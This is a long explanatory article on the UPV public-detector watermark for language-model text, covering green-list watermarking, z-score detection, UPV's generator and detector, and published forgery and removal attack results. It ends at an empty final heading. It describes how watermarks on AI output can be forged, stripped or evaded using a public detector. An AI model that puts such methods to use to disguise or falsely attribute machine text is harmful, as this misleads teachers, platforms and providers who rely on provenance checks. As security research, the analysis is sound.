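# UPV: an unforgeable, publicly verifiable watermark for large language models

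## Why a watermark detector is hard to publish

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but a detector can find it and report that the text probably came from that model. UPV ("unforgeable publicly verifiable") is a text watermark that Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) designed in *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* so that anyone could run the detector without gaining the means to fake a positive result.

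The usual text watermark uses the same secret key to embed the mark and to detect it, so a provider that publishes its detector also reveals how to embed the mark. This problem is easiest to see in the green-list watermark, the best-known scheme that has it. UPV keeps much of that scheme's machinery.

### How the green-list watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a raw score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 or more. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities or, in greedy decoding, picks the most likely one.

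Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, step in between the scoring and the draw. In the version with a secret key, the procedure for each new token runs as follows:

1. Feed the key and the preceding token (or the last few) into a pseudorandom function, and use the output to seed a random number generator.
2. With that generator, split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
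3. Add a constant δ to the logit of every green token and leave the red ones alone.
4. Apply the softmax and draw the next token as before.

The fraction γ is the green ratio and δ is the watermark strength. The window size w is the number of consecutive tokens, including the candidate, that determine whether the candidate is green, so a scheme that looks back at one token has w = 2. The same key and preceding tokens always give the same split, so anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists later. The split changes with the preceding tokens, so the scheme does not favour any particular word throughout a text.

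Suppose two tokens each have a 50% chance without the watermark, and one of them is green. Setting δ = 2 multiplies the green token's weight by e², about 7.39, which raises its probability to 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or about 88%.

The push toward green tokens has much less effect when one token is far more likely than the rest. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack". If "Obama" has a 99% probability and is red, it still comes out about 93% of the time at δ = 2, even if every other token is green. An earlier, "hard" version of the scheme banned red tokens outright and would have forced the model to write something else. The softer rule avoids this, but it leaves little of the watermark in predictable text.

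Detection does not need the language model at all. Whoever holds the key splits the text into tokens, rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens fall on it. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit green a fraction γ of the time. The z-score measures how far the count G, in a text of T tokens, lies above that expectation, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

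With γ = 0.5, 200 tokens of unwatermarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7.07. If the count is 140, then z = (140 − 100)/√50 ≈ 5.66, and chance alone would produce a score that high less than once in a hundred million texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly use a threshold of z = 4, which requires at least 129 green tokens at this length. In theory, this gives a false positive rate (the share of unwatermarked texts wrongly flagged) of about 3 in 100,000.

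They tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, which continued roughly 500 news-like web texts for about 200 tokens each. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the continuations averaged 159.5 green tokens, a z-score of about 8.4, and 98.4% of the continuations exceeded the threshold. Halving δ to 1 cut the detection rate to 76.7%. The misses were mostly low-entropy passages, where the model had few plausible choices, and many of these were near-copies of text it had memorised.

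None of the human-written texts in the reported runs tested positive, though a sample of 500 is far too small to confirm a rate of 3 in 100,000. The theory is also known to fail on repetitive text, because a repeated phrase gets the same colours every time. A human text that often repeats "Barack Obama" could therefore collect many green tokens by accident. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a green-list test with that correction and reports six false positives in a million unwatermarked texts, at a nominal rate of 1 in 100,000. This is good evidence that the count is reliable when repeated phrases are counted once.

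### Whoever can count green tokens can choose them

The two relevant attacks are removal and forgery. Removal means changing watermarked text until it no longer tests as watermarked. Forgery, which some papers call spoofing, means getting text to test as watermarked when the watermarked model did not write it.

Removing a watermark hurts those who rely on the detector. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) mentions schools and filters against spam and misinformation. Forgery hurts the provider first, since an attacker can make a defamatory sentence appear to come from its model or fabricate evidence of compliance. It can presumably hurt an ordinary writer too, if someone alters the writer's own essay until it tests as machine-made.

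Kirchenbauer and colleagues were open to publishing the detection algorithm so that others, such as social media platforms, could run it themselves. But they had in mind an attacker who wants text without a watermark, and counting green tokens is fairly robust against that attacker. In their example, every token in a 1,000-token text is green. Someone who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 positions red, because each change affects both the token itself and the list for the next one. The z-score is still about 6.3. Removing the watermark requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens.

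By the same arithmetic, forgery is much easier. A human-written text of 1,000 tokens has about 500 green tokens and needs 564 to pass z = 4. If each swap can turn two positions green, 32 swaps are enough, or about 3% of the text. A forger with the key can also avoid swaps entirely by running any other language model and adding δ to the green logits exactly as the provider does. The test cannot distinguish the resulting watermark from the provider's.

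The 32 swaps are a best case, since each substitute also has to make sense in its sentence. Milis and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Maryland, measured how often attacks succeed in practice. One of their targets was a green-list watermark with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, with the detection threshold set for a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The most open detector they tried shows every token's score, and its key is public. The forger starts from human answers to everyday questions and either has a small model rephrase them or swaps up to 10% of the words. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

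| Attack on the green-list watermark | No access to a detector | Yes-or-no answers only | Score of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Removal by word swaps | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Forgery by word swaps | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Keeping the key secret does little to prevent removal, because rephrasing removes this watermark nine times in ten without any help from a detector. Secrecy does more to prevent forgery. Making the key public takes a forger who rephrases text from almost never succeeding to succeeding on most texts. Word swaps remain ineffective with a public key, at least within the 10% limit, so the danger comes mainly from a forger who has a model rewrite the whole text.

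### What secrecy costs the outside checker

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format so that it is detectable as artificial, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). An amendment gave systems on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*. California has a separate duty to offer a free detection tool. When it took effect, it covered image, video and audio content but not text, as Luan and colleagues note. SB 1000, in force since 30 September 2026, rewrote that duty and removed the threshold of a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

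A provider that wants to keep its key secret can also keep its detector private. This is the safest course against forgery, but it leaves teachers, editors and rival platforms without a detector to run. According to Milis and colleagues, most providers do this, so anyone who wants to check a text depends on each provider granting access. A checker may have to ask several providers, since one provider's key cannot show whether another provider's model wrote the text.

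The alternative is to keep the key secret and run the detector as a service. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this private mode, and they warn that the operator has to watch for people who submit many small variants of one text. An attacker who submits enough tokens can work out the lists without seeing the key. Tabulating all the lists takes about |V|^w tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens at w = 2 and 125 trillion at w = 3. A partial table would take fewer.

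Widening the window makes this kind of theft harder, but it also makes the watermark easier to remove, because each edited token changes the lists for more of the tokens after it. For the plain version of the scheme, Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend looking back at two or three tokens (w = 3 or 4).

Luan and colleagues describe two drawbacks of a detection service for the person checking a text. The checker must hand over the text, which may be a confidential report or proprietary code, and must trust the answer, although the operator may have an interest in the result. Their example is Google's SynthID, which has marked more than ten billion pieces of content and whose detector is a portal that Google runs.

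Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) describes a mark that only a holder of the key can detect. Anthropic also promises a detection service "soon". The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which changes the source of randomness used to draw tokens and does not add to any logits. Like the green list, it depends on a secret key.

A detection service doesn't completely stop forgers either. Yes-or-no answers barely helped them in tests by Milis and colleagues. But Luan and colleagues used exact feedback from the detection service to build texts that passed all three green-list detectors they tried, without knowing the key. Their method works only if the interface meets the conditions they state. How much a service reveals seems to depend on how detailed its answers are and how many queries it allows.

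### What UPV set out to do

Liu and colleagues argue that existing detection algorithms are "susceptible to security breaches and counterfeiting during public detection" because they need the same secret key that was used to mark the text. UPV instead uses one neural network to mark the text and a different one, which the provider can give to anybody, to detect the mark. Anyone with a copy of the public network could test a confidential document on their own machine, as often as they liked, without the provider seeing the document or being able to refuse. A forger would have a copy too, so the scheme's resistance to forgery depends on how much can be learned about the secret network from the public one.

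The work first appeared in July 2023, and the final version was published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024. A conference page still lists it under its earlier title, *A Private Watermark for Large Language Models*. Changing the title was sensible, because Kirchenbauer and colleagues use "private" for a watermark whose key stays behind a service, which is close to the opposite of what UPV is for.

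The abstract changed along with the title. The older version calls UPV "the first private watermarking algorithm" to use different networks for generating and detecting the watermark. The final version drops the word "first" and adds a phrase about public detection. In October 2023, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) had also claimed a "first", for a provable scheme with a private key for marking and a public key for detection. The final abstract reports "high complexity" in forging the watermark from the detection network. That describes how hard the attack looked under analysis, and a cryptographer would expect much more from the word "unforgeable".

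## Building the generator and the detector

Like the green-list watermark, UPV adds δ to the logits of green tokens, but it uses a secret network, the generator, to select the green tokens. The provider then uses the generator to train the public network, the detector.

The code that Liu and colleagues released builds the generator and detector in four steps: make training examples for the generator, train it, use it to label random lists of tokens, and train the detector on those labeled lists. The language model is not used in training, only to watermark real text and for testing.

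### The generator

The generator takes w consecutive tokens and determines whether the last one is green. It receives each token as its vocabulary ID number, written in binary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so each ID needs 16 bits, because 15 bits cover only 32,768. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would need 18 bits.

A five-layer embedding network E turns each ID into a list of 64 numbers, called an embedding. The generator joins the w embeddings end to end (written ⊕) and passes them through a three-layer network, FFN, which returns a single score for the last token:

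$$W(x_{n-w+1},\dots,x_n) = \mathrm{FFN}\big(E(x_{n-w+1}) \oplus \cdots \oplus E(x_n)\big)$$

The final output is 1 for green and 0 otherwise. With w = 5, the layer sizes add up to about 42,500 parameters, which Liu and colleagues round to 43,000. About 17,700 of these belong to the embedding network. The binary input keeps the generator small. A conventional table with 64 numbers for each GPT-2 token would need 3.2 million parameters by itself.

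UPV trains the network on 5,000 randomly generated examples, exactly half of them labelled green, for 500 steps in batches of 32. Any rule the network learns will do, as long as outsiders can't guess it and it makes about half of all tokens green. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ possible windows of five tokens, so nearly all of the rule comes from how the trained network happens to generalize from those 5,000 examples.

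Ideally, the share of green tokens would be γ after every context. The green-list scheme guarantees this because it always picks a green list of the right size. A balanced training set only pushes the average toward γ, and the share after any one context can be higher or lower. Liu and colleagues report an average close to 0.5 by the end of training, with a standard deviation σ of at most 0.02.

### Marking text, and choosing the settings

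To write each new token, the provider's software does the following:

1. Get the logits from the language model and keep the K highest-scoring candidates.
2. For each candidate, form a window from the last w − 1 tokens of the text and the candidate itself.
3. Run all K windows through the generator in one batch.
4. Add δ to the logits of the green candidates and draw the token as in the green-list scheme.

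UPV also works with beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the best B. Here the generator labels only candidates that score above the B-th best minus δ, because a lower-scoring candidate would not reach the top B even with the bonus of δ.

The default settings are K = 20, δ = 2, γ = 0.5 and w = 5. At K = 1 there would be no watermark at all, since the software would have nothing to choose between. Raising K gives the watermark more candidates to work with, although the language model rarely picks the low-ranked ones anyway. The cost grows slowly at first. In timings by Liu and colleagues, the generator needed 0.62 seconds for a 200-token text at K = 20, 0.67 at K = 2,000 and 1.20 at K = 20,000, while memory use rose from 23 to 228 megabytes. (Labelling the entire vocabulary was far slower when Luan and colleagues tried it.)

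Raising δ makes the watermark easier to detect and the text less fluent, as measured by perplexity (how surprising the text is to another language model). The value of 2 is a compromise, and a much higher value improves detection only slightly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that raising δ from 2 to 5 for the green-list watermark at γ = 0.5 added only 1.2 percentage points to the detection rate. The effect on quality also depends on the task. In translation tests, UPV lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, by 1.3 points on average, but the drop ranged from zero for English to German to 3.9 points for French to English.

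The evidence on the best γ is mixed. A smaller γ makes each green token stronger evidence, but leaves fewer green tokens to choose from. Kirchenbauer and colleagues got the best trade-off between watermark strength and fluency at γ = 0.1. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) favours 0.5, which gave the highest green-token ratio for most of the watermarks it compares. Very small values are a particular problem for UPV because, if each of 20 candidates had a 10% chance of being green, about one step in eight would have no green candidate.

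The window size matters most for security, since a wider window makes the rule harder to steal but the watermark easier to remove. Shen, Huang and Wan (2025) measured this on a green-list variant in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*. After ChatGPT rewrote the texts, a detector set to a 1% false positive rate still caught 73.5% of them when the scheme looked back at four tokens, but only 49.5% at eight and 32.4% at 32. Forging the watermark from token statistics became harder as the window grew.

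In their variant, a single token in the window determines the green list, whereas UPV's generator uses all w tokens. The percentages therefore don't apply to UPV, though the direction of the effect should. UPV's default of w = 5 is already above the three or four that Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend for the plain green-list scheme.

### Adjusting the z-score

Whoever holds the generator can detect the watermark by counting green tokens and computing the z-score. Because the generator's green ratio varies, Liu and colleagues add a term to the variance:

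$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T + \sigma^2 T}}$$

As before, G is the number of green tokens and T is the length of the text. With σ = 0.02 and T = 200, the extra term is 0.0004 × 200 = 0.08, compared with a main term of 50. A text with 140 green tokens therefore scores 5.65 instead of 5.66.

The correction is this small because the formula assumes that errors in the green ratio are independent from one token to the next, so they mostly cancel out. If the ratio were instead off by the same amount throughout a text, the expected count would shift by T times the error, and the extra variance would be σ²T², or 0.0004 × 40,000 = 16. The same 140 green tokens would then score 40/√66, or about 4.92. The problem gets worse with length. At 1,000 tokens, the extra term would be 400, against a main term of 250. Liu and colleagues do not work out this case.

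Real text probably lies somewhere between the two cases. A text about one subject repeats words and phrases, and the generator's bias for those phrases is repeated too. Tests by Liu and colleagues on LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, provide some evidence of this. The z-scores of the human-written texts centred on about −1 instead of the expected 0. At 200 tokens, that is about 93 green tokens instead of 100, a green ratio of 0.465. The shift of 0.035 is larger than σ, and adjusting the variance cannot correct it because it moves the mean. Luan and colleagues later found far more unwatermarked texts above z = 4 than the textbook formula predicts.

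A builder therefore has to score a large sample of human text and see where the scores fall. The builder has to repeat this for every tokenizer, because the generator uses only token ID numbers and another tokenizer gives the same word a different number.

UPV's formula also lacks the usual correction for repeated phrases, which is to count each one only once. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reports an extreme case for the green-list watermark, in which an unwatermarked 256-token text was so repetitive that the calculated probability of its score arising by chance was 10⁻²¹. A five-token window repeats less often than a two-token one, but lists, tables and boilerplate could still repeat enough to distort the score.

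### The detector

The public detector must reach the same result without labelling individual tokens. It passes every token ID in the text through a copy of the generator's embedding network, whose weights stay fixed during training. The embeddings then go into an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes them one at a time and keeps a running memory that it learns when to update and when to clear. After the last token, a final layer turns the memory into a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 means "watermarked".

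Liu and colleagues describe the LSTM inconsistently, giving it two layers in the experimental setup and five in the appendix. At the stated width of 128, two layers have about 230,000 parameters and five have about 630,000. The command for training the detector includes an option for five layers, but this probably refers to the embedding network, because the generator's command has the same option. Anyone reproducing the results would need to check the model definition in the code. The appendix also gives the batch size as both 32 and 64.

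The training data are 10,000 lists of 200 random token IDs. The generator colours every token, and a list counts as watermarked if its adjusted z-score exceeds a chosen threshold. Half the lists should be watermarked, but at a threshold of 4, only about 3 in 100,000 lists drawn uniformly at random would qualify, so a set of 10,000 would probably contain none. The builder therefore has to steer some lists toward green tokens, presumably by using the generator to choose the tokens.

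Meaningless lists are enough to train the detector because a token's colour depends only on the IDs in its window, not on whether the passage makes sense. In principle, this also avoids a common weakness of trained classifiers, which tend to do badly on kinds of text missing from their training data.

Liu and colleagues tested this on three categories of DBpedia Class, a set of short encyclopedia-style descriptions. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged texts that are watermarked) and recall (the share of watermarked texts that get flagged) into one score out of 100. The detector scored 99.6 on agents, 98.9 on places and 98.3 on species. Counting green tokens scored 99.8, 99.7 and 99.5. The results are encouraging, but the three categories are similar in style, and program code or dialogue would be a harder test.

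The detector has to generalise from a tiny sample, since 10,000 random lists contain about two million of some 3 × 10²³ possible five-token windows. Liu and colleagues' other argument, that random lists cover all plausible texts, therefore can't be literally true. Random lists also almost never repeat a window, so the detector gets almost no examples from which to learn to discount repeated phrases.

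The first w − 1 tokens of a text have too few predecessors to fill a window. For labelling, Liu and colleagues therefore treat the text as a circle, so that the last tokens come before the first. In a text ABCDEF with w = 3, the window for A is EFA and the window for B is FAB.

UPV uses the circle for security. Without it, the last token F would belong to only one window, DEF. An attacker could keep ABCDE fixed, try different tokens at the end and watch the detector's score. If A and B scored clearly higher than C and D, A and B must be green after DE. In a circle, every new last token changes three windows, and the score reflects all three. This makes the colours harder but not impossible to work out. The circle reduces accuracy only slightly, because it makes the labels of only the first w − 1 tokens effectively random, or four tokens in 200 at the default setting.

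### How well a finished build detects

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on three language models, all small by today's standards: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B. For each setting, they took 500 human-written texts and had the model write 500 watermarked ones of about 200 tokens. The model started from the first 30 words of texts in C4 (a large collection of web pages) or DBpedia Class. The table compares the F1 scores of the public detector with those of key-based detection, in which the holder of the generator counts green tokens.

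| Model and decoding | C4, key-based | C4, public detector | DBpedia, key-based | DBpedia, public detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, top-K | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2, beam search | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| OPT-1.3B, top-K | 99.8 | 97.5 | 99.7 | 98.0 |
| OPT-1.3B, beam search | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, top-K | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.5 | 97.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, beam search | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 |

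The public detector performs almost as well as key-based detection in every setting, even though it never learns the colour of any token. Most of the gap comes from missed watermarks. With top-K sampling, the public detector missed 2.9% of watermarked texts on average, against 0.9% for key-based detection. The worst case was OPT-1.3B on C4, where the rates were 4.7% and 0.4%.

For LLaMA-7B on C4, where the threshold was z = 3, the detector was nearly perfect on texts that scored well above or below 3 and much less reliable on those close to it. Few test texts scored close to 3, because the watermarked ones centred on about 9 and the human ones on about −1. Shorter texts would be harder to classify, because the z-score of a watermarked text with a given share of green tokens grows with the square root of its length. One that scores 9 at 200 tokens would score only about 4.5 at 50.

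The detector depends heavily on the shared embedding network. When Liu and colleagues made the detector learn its own embeddings from scratch, F1 fell by 72 points on average, and for OPT-1.3B on C4 it fell to zero because the detector missed every watermarked text. The best F1 without sharing was 76.9, for LLaMA-7B on DBpedia, and that detector wrongly flagged 42% of the human texts. Starting from the shared embeddings but letting training adjust them lowered F1 by 11.1 points, perhaps because the adjusted embeddings fitted the 10,000 training lists too closely. A provider who wants a working detector therefore has to publish about two fifths of the generator's parameters with it, which may help a forger.

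### The thresholds behind the low false positive rates

The public detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of human texts on average, and key-based detection flagged 0.1%. These figures depend on thresholds that Liu and colleagues set separately for each model: z = 1 for GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B, and z = 3 for LLaMA-7B. They explain that the models vary in their sensitivity to the watermark and that using separate thresholds makes comparison easier. In the instructions with their code, they tell users to set an appropriate value for each experiment, and their example command uses 4.

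A threshold of 1 is very low. A 200-token text passes it with 108 green tokens. If the scores of human texts followed a standard normal distribution, about 16% would pass, or around 80 of the 500 in each test. Key-based detection flagged at most one. Even if the scores centred on −1, as they did for LLaMA-7B, with a standard deviation of 1, about 11 texts should have passed.

The low rate at z = 1 therefore comes from how these texts happened to score with this generator. A generator trained from a different random start might score human text higher, and if those scores centred on +1, a threshold of 1 would flag about half of the texts. The F1 scores are good evidence that the detector can separate the two groups given a suitable threshold, but a provider can't use them to predict the false positive rate of a new build.

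Correcting a badly chosen threshold is also more work than in the green-list scheme, where the operator only changes a number. In UPV the threshold determines the labels on the detector's training lists, so to change it the provider has to relabel the lists, train a new detector and get everyone to replace the old one. Users can require a score above 0.5 from the existing detector, but no formula converts that score into a z-score or a false positive rate.

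## Testing whether the public detector helps a forger

A forger who knew which tokens the generator labels green could watermark any text exactly as the provider does. Liu and colleagues therefore ask how much of the generator's rule an attacker could recover from the detector. They assume the attacker has the detector's structure and parameters and tries to label as many windows of w tokens as possible correctly. They argue that this is very hard and report two attacks that failed except at small window sizes.

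### Why the rule should be hard to recover

The provider can easily train a detector from the generator, since it can label as many training lists as it needs. Recovering the generator from the detector is harder because each verdict covers a whole text. If the detector accepts a 200-token list at a threshold of z = 4, at least 129 of the tokens should be green, but the verdict doesn't show which ones. Liu and colleagues compare this to asymmetric cryptography, where computing a public key from a private one is easy but the reverse is infeasible.

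The argument assumes that a forger can learn only from the detector's output. Liu and colleagues consider it "nearly impossible" to infer the rule from the detector's parameters, because neural networks are black boxes. People can rarely read a rule off a network's weights, but a published network is not a black box in the security sense, which is a system whose insides the attacker cannot access. Anyone who has the weights can calculate how each part of the input affects the score.

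A forger can also compare the detector's scores for two nearly identical texts to learn something about the tokens that differ, which is why UPV treats a text as a circle.

### Two attempts to recover it

In the first attack, reverse training, Liu and colleagues had the detector judge 10,000 random lists of 100 to 200 tokens and fitted a new generator W′ to the verdicts. They gave the attack a head start by building the published embedding network into W′. For each list, W′ labels every window, and the average of its labels is

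$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{T-w}\sum_i W'(x_i,\dots,x_{i+w-1})$$

Training then adjusts W′ to reduce the loss

$$L = -D(x)\log\hat{p} - (1-D(x))\log(1-\hat{p})$$

where D(x) is 1 if the detector accepts the list and 0 if it doesn't.

The recovered rule got worse as the window size w grew, until its F1 score reached 0.5, the level of random guessing. Adding more lists helped at first, but the gains eventually became marginal. This is evidence that a wide window protects the rule, though the attack did recover part of it at small window sizes.

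The attack was fairly crude because its training loss poorly reflects how the detector classifies a list. The loss is lowest when W′ labels every token green in an accepted list and every token red in a rejected one. But an accepted list may be only 65% green, and a typical rejected list is about 50% green. The training still pushes W′ in roughly the right direction.

The choice of lists, which the appendix describes only as random, may have weakened the attack further. If they were uniformly random, a detector with a threshold of z = 3 should flag about 13 of the 10,000 as watermarked, and one with a threshold of 4 probably none. W′ would then have had almost no positive examples to learn from, whereas a determined forger would choose more informative inputs.

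The second attack, frequency analysis, doesn't use the detector. The attacker collects a large amount of watermarked text and looks for tokens that follow a given prefix of w − 1 tokens more often than in ordinary text. Following earlier work by Sadasivan and others, Liu and colleagues examined the 181 most common prefixes.

Common prefixes quickly become rare as the window grows. At w = 2, the most common prefix is the word "the", which makes up 4% of text. The most common prefix makes up 1.8% at w = 3, 0.4% at w = 4 and 0.008% at w = 5. A million tokens of text would contain it about 40,000 times at w = 2 but only 80 times at w = 5. Liu and colleagues found the attack useless unless the window was particularly small, even with extra data.

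The attack could hardly have succeeded at w = 5. Even if all 181 prefixes were as common as the first, they would cover less than 1.5% of a text, so a forger who recovered the colours after all of them would still know almost nothing about the rest of the text.

Milis and colleagues tried a stronger statistical attack on a different watermark and also found that the attack's success depended heavily on the window size. The attack forged most texts without access to a detector when the watermark's rule looked back at two tokens (w = 3), but succeeded at most 3% of the time when the rule looked back at three.

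That result may not apply to UPV. Most watermarks choose their green tokens with a pseudorandom function, so knowing the colours after one prefix gives no information about the colours after another. UPV's generator is a neural network, which may well give windows with similar embeddings the same label. A forger could then infer the labels of rare windows from those of common ones, which isn't possible with a table of frequencies.

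### How accurate a stolen rule has to be

Liu and colleagues tested how accurately a forger must recover the rule. They generated text with rules of varying accuracy, at a watermark strength of 2, and ran the usual detectors on it. They concluded that forgery requires a recovered rule with an F1 score above 90.

A simple calculation suggests that a less accurate rule would be enough for forgery. Suppose the forger's rule gives each token the right colour with probability a, independently of the other tokens. (If half the tokens are green and errors are equally common in both directions, F1 equals a.) Using this rule instead of the true one multiplies the average z-score by 2a − 1. Genuine watermarked texts from LLaMA-7B scored about 9, so forgeries made with a rule that is right 75% of the time should average 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, which is above that model's threshold of 3.

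Real errors are probably not independent. If they cluster in common phrases, the forger would need a better rule than this calculation implies. But a forger who cares little about fluency can use a strength well above 2. The F1 score also averages over many texts, while someone who wants to frame a provider may need only one forged text to pass. The figure of 90 therefore applies to one way of forging and shouldn't be used as a safety margin.

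### Two meanings of "unforgeable"

Both attacks try to recover the generator's rule, and in the UPV paper "unforgeable" means that this is difficult. Cryptographers use the word for a much stronger property. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, define it for image watermarks roughly as follows. The provider creates a secret key and a public key pk and uses the secret one to watermark some content, which gives x′. The attacker receives pk and x′, knows every detail of the scheme except the secret key, and outputs some content x*. The scheme is unforgeable if, for every efficient attacker,

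$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Detect}(pk, x^*) = \text{true and } x^* \neq x'\big] \le \epsilon$$

where ε is a very small number. Read literally, this counts a lightly edited copy of x′ as a forgery, so a watermark that is meant to survive editing needs an exception for permitted changes. Otherwise the attacker wins by finding anything new that the detector accepts, whether or not this reveals anything about the secret key.

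UPV does not meet this standard at its measured error rates. The public detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of human texts on average, so anyone who ran it on a few hundred unrelated human texts could expect to find one that it flags. A forger with a particular message could generate many versions of it and keep one that passes. If each version independently had a 0.4% chance of passing, at least one of a thousand versions would pass about 98% of the time. The true figure could be much lower or higher because versions of one message share a lot of wording, but the forger can run the detector locally and test as many versions as they like.

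A false positive rate of one in a billion would make this kind of search take a lot of computation. Tests on 500 human texts at a time can't show that a detector's rate is anywhere near that low.

The provider can check for some of these forgeries by counting green tokens with the generator, since a text that passed only because the detector made a mistake would probably score like unwatermarked text. This would help the provider in a dispute, but not a teacher or editor who has only the public detector.

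### What attackers do with published networks

A forger can also use the weights to work out which changes to the input would raise the score, which is far more efficient than trial and error. Fairoze and colleagues tested this on image-embedding networks, which turn pictures into lists of numbers so that software can recognise altered copies. They measured AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One of the best networks, SSCD, scored 0.986 on ordinary images. After a standard attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 parts in 255, it scored 0.057, so it ranked most unrelated pictures as more similar than true copies.

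Fairoze and colleagues also cite the example of NeuralHash, an image-matching network that Apple put on users' devices in 2021. Attackers soon made it match unrelated images. The researchers prove that a robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable image watermark is possible in theory, but they conclude that one can't be built with current networks because these are too easy to fool. They expect any public detector that relies on deep learning to face the same kind of attack.

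Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, found a similar weakness when they tried to erase image watermarks. With full access to two modern neural detectors, an attacker could erase the watermarks with changes close to the rounding error of the pixel values. Erasing Broken-Arrows, an older watermark based on signal processing, took about a hundred times as much distortion (measured as squared error), even when the attacker had its secret key. Gesny and Giboulot argue that a neural detector has no separate key to keep secret, so publishing the detector compromises the whole scheme.

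Text is harder to attack this way than images are, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole word. Attackers have overcome this obstacle before, though. The word-swap attack that Milis and colleagues use on watermarks resembles earlier attacks on text classifiers, and UPV's detector is a text classifier.

### How much a detector gives away

Milis and colleagues did not include UPV in their October 2026 tests of public detectors. In their survey of related work, they describe it as unforgeable even with a shared detector, apparently based on the original paper. Nobody seems to have published an attack on UPV itself.

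Without a detector, forgery almost never succeeded. The table shows the results when the attacker could see either the detector's yes-or-no answers or the score of every token. Besides the green-list watermark, it covers Gumbel-max, which leaves the average probability of each token unchanged and embeds its pattern in the random draw that picks each token. The two-key versions randomly choose which key marks each token. All the keys were public in these tests.

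| Watermark | Rephrasing, yes-or-no answers | Rephrasing, token scores | Word swaps, yes-or-no answers | Word swaps, token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, one key | 1.1% | 78.6% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Green list, two keys | 0.9% | 38.8% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Gumbel-max, one key | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Gumbel-max, two keys | 0.3% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 48.3% |

Token scores made at least one kind of forgery practical against every watermark tested, and Milis and colleagues conclude that a provider should not release a fully transparent detector. Yes-or-no answers seem almost harmless, but the rephrasing attacker who received them submitted only a handful of versions of each text. They suggest limiting how many queries a user can make, which a provider can't do once people have downloaded the detector network.

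UPV's detector falls between the two settings because it gives one score for the whole text. Milis and colleagues consider a detector of this kind, which returns a single p-value (the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least as high). They say it behaves much like a detector that shows token scores, because an attacker can estimate a token's contribution from how the total changes when the token is present. The attacker needs at least twice as many queries, and the main defence is again to limit the number of queries.

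It therefore seems likely that releasing UPV's detector is more like publishing token scores than answering yes or no, though there are reasons to expect a smaller leak. UPV's score is a neural network's estimate, not an exact sum over tokens. It probably stays close to 0 or 1 except near the threshold, so most small changes would barely move it. UPV also treats the text as circular, so adding one token changes the windows of the first few tokens too. This makes the feedback noisier, but a forger with the weights has tools that Milis and colleagues did not give their attackers. The 78.6% success rate is a reason to test UPV, but not a basis for predicting the result.

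### Removal with the detector in hand

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the watermark survives rewriting by GPT-3.5, but the rewriter had no access to the detector. They write that resistance to repeated rewriting or stronger attacks remains unexplored. UPV is meant to give everyone the detector, so the test leaves out attackers who would have it after a public release.

The detector makes little difference to an attacker willing to rewrite the whole text, since rephrasing removes most watermarks without it. It helps more when the attacker wants to keep most of the wording. When Milis and colleagues limited the attacker to swapping 10% of the words, the attacker removed the one-key Gumbel-max watermark 1.5% of the time without a detector and 72.2% of the time with token scores. For the two-key green list, the rate rose from 34.4% to 98.7%.

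An attacker can use even a yes-or-no detector to tell when to stop editing. Rephrasing attacks that used one removed the watermark more often and changed the text less than those that didn't. With UPV, a student could check an essay at home and keep editing until the detector no longer flagged it.

### Keeping half of the watermark private

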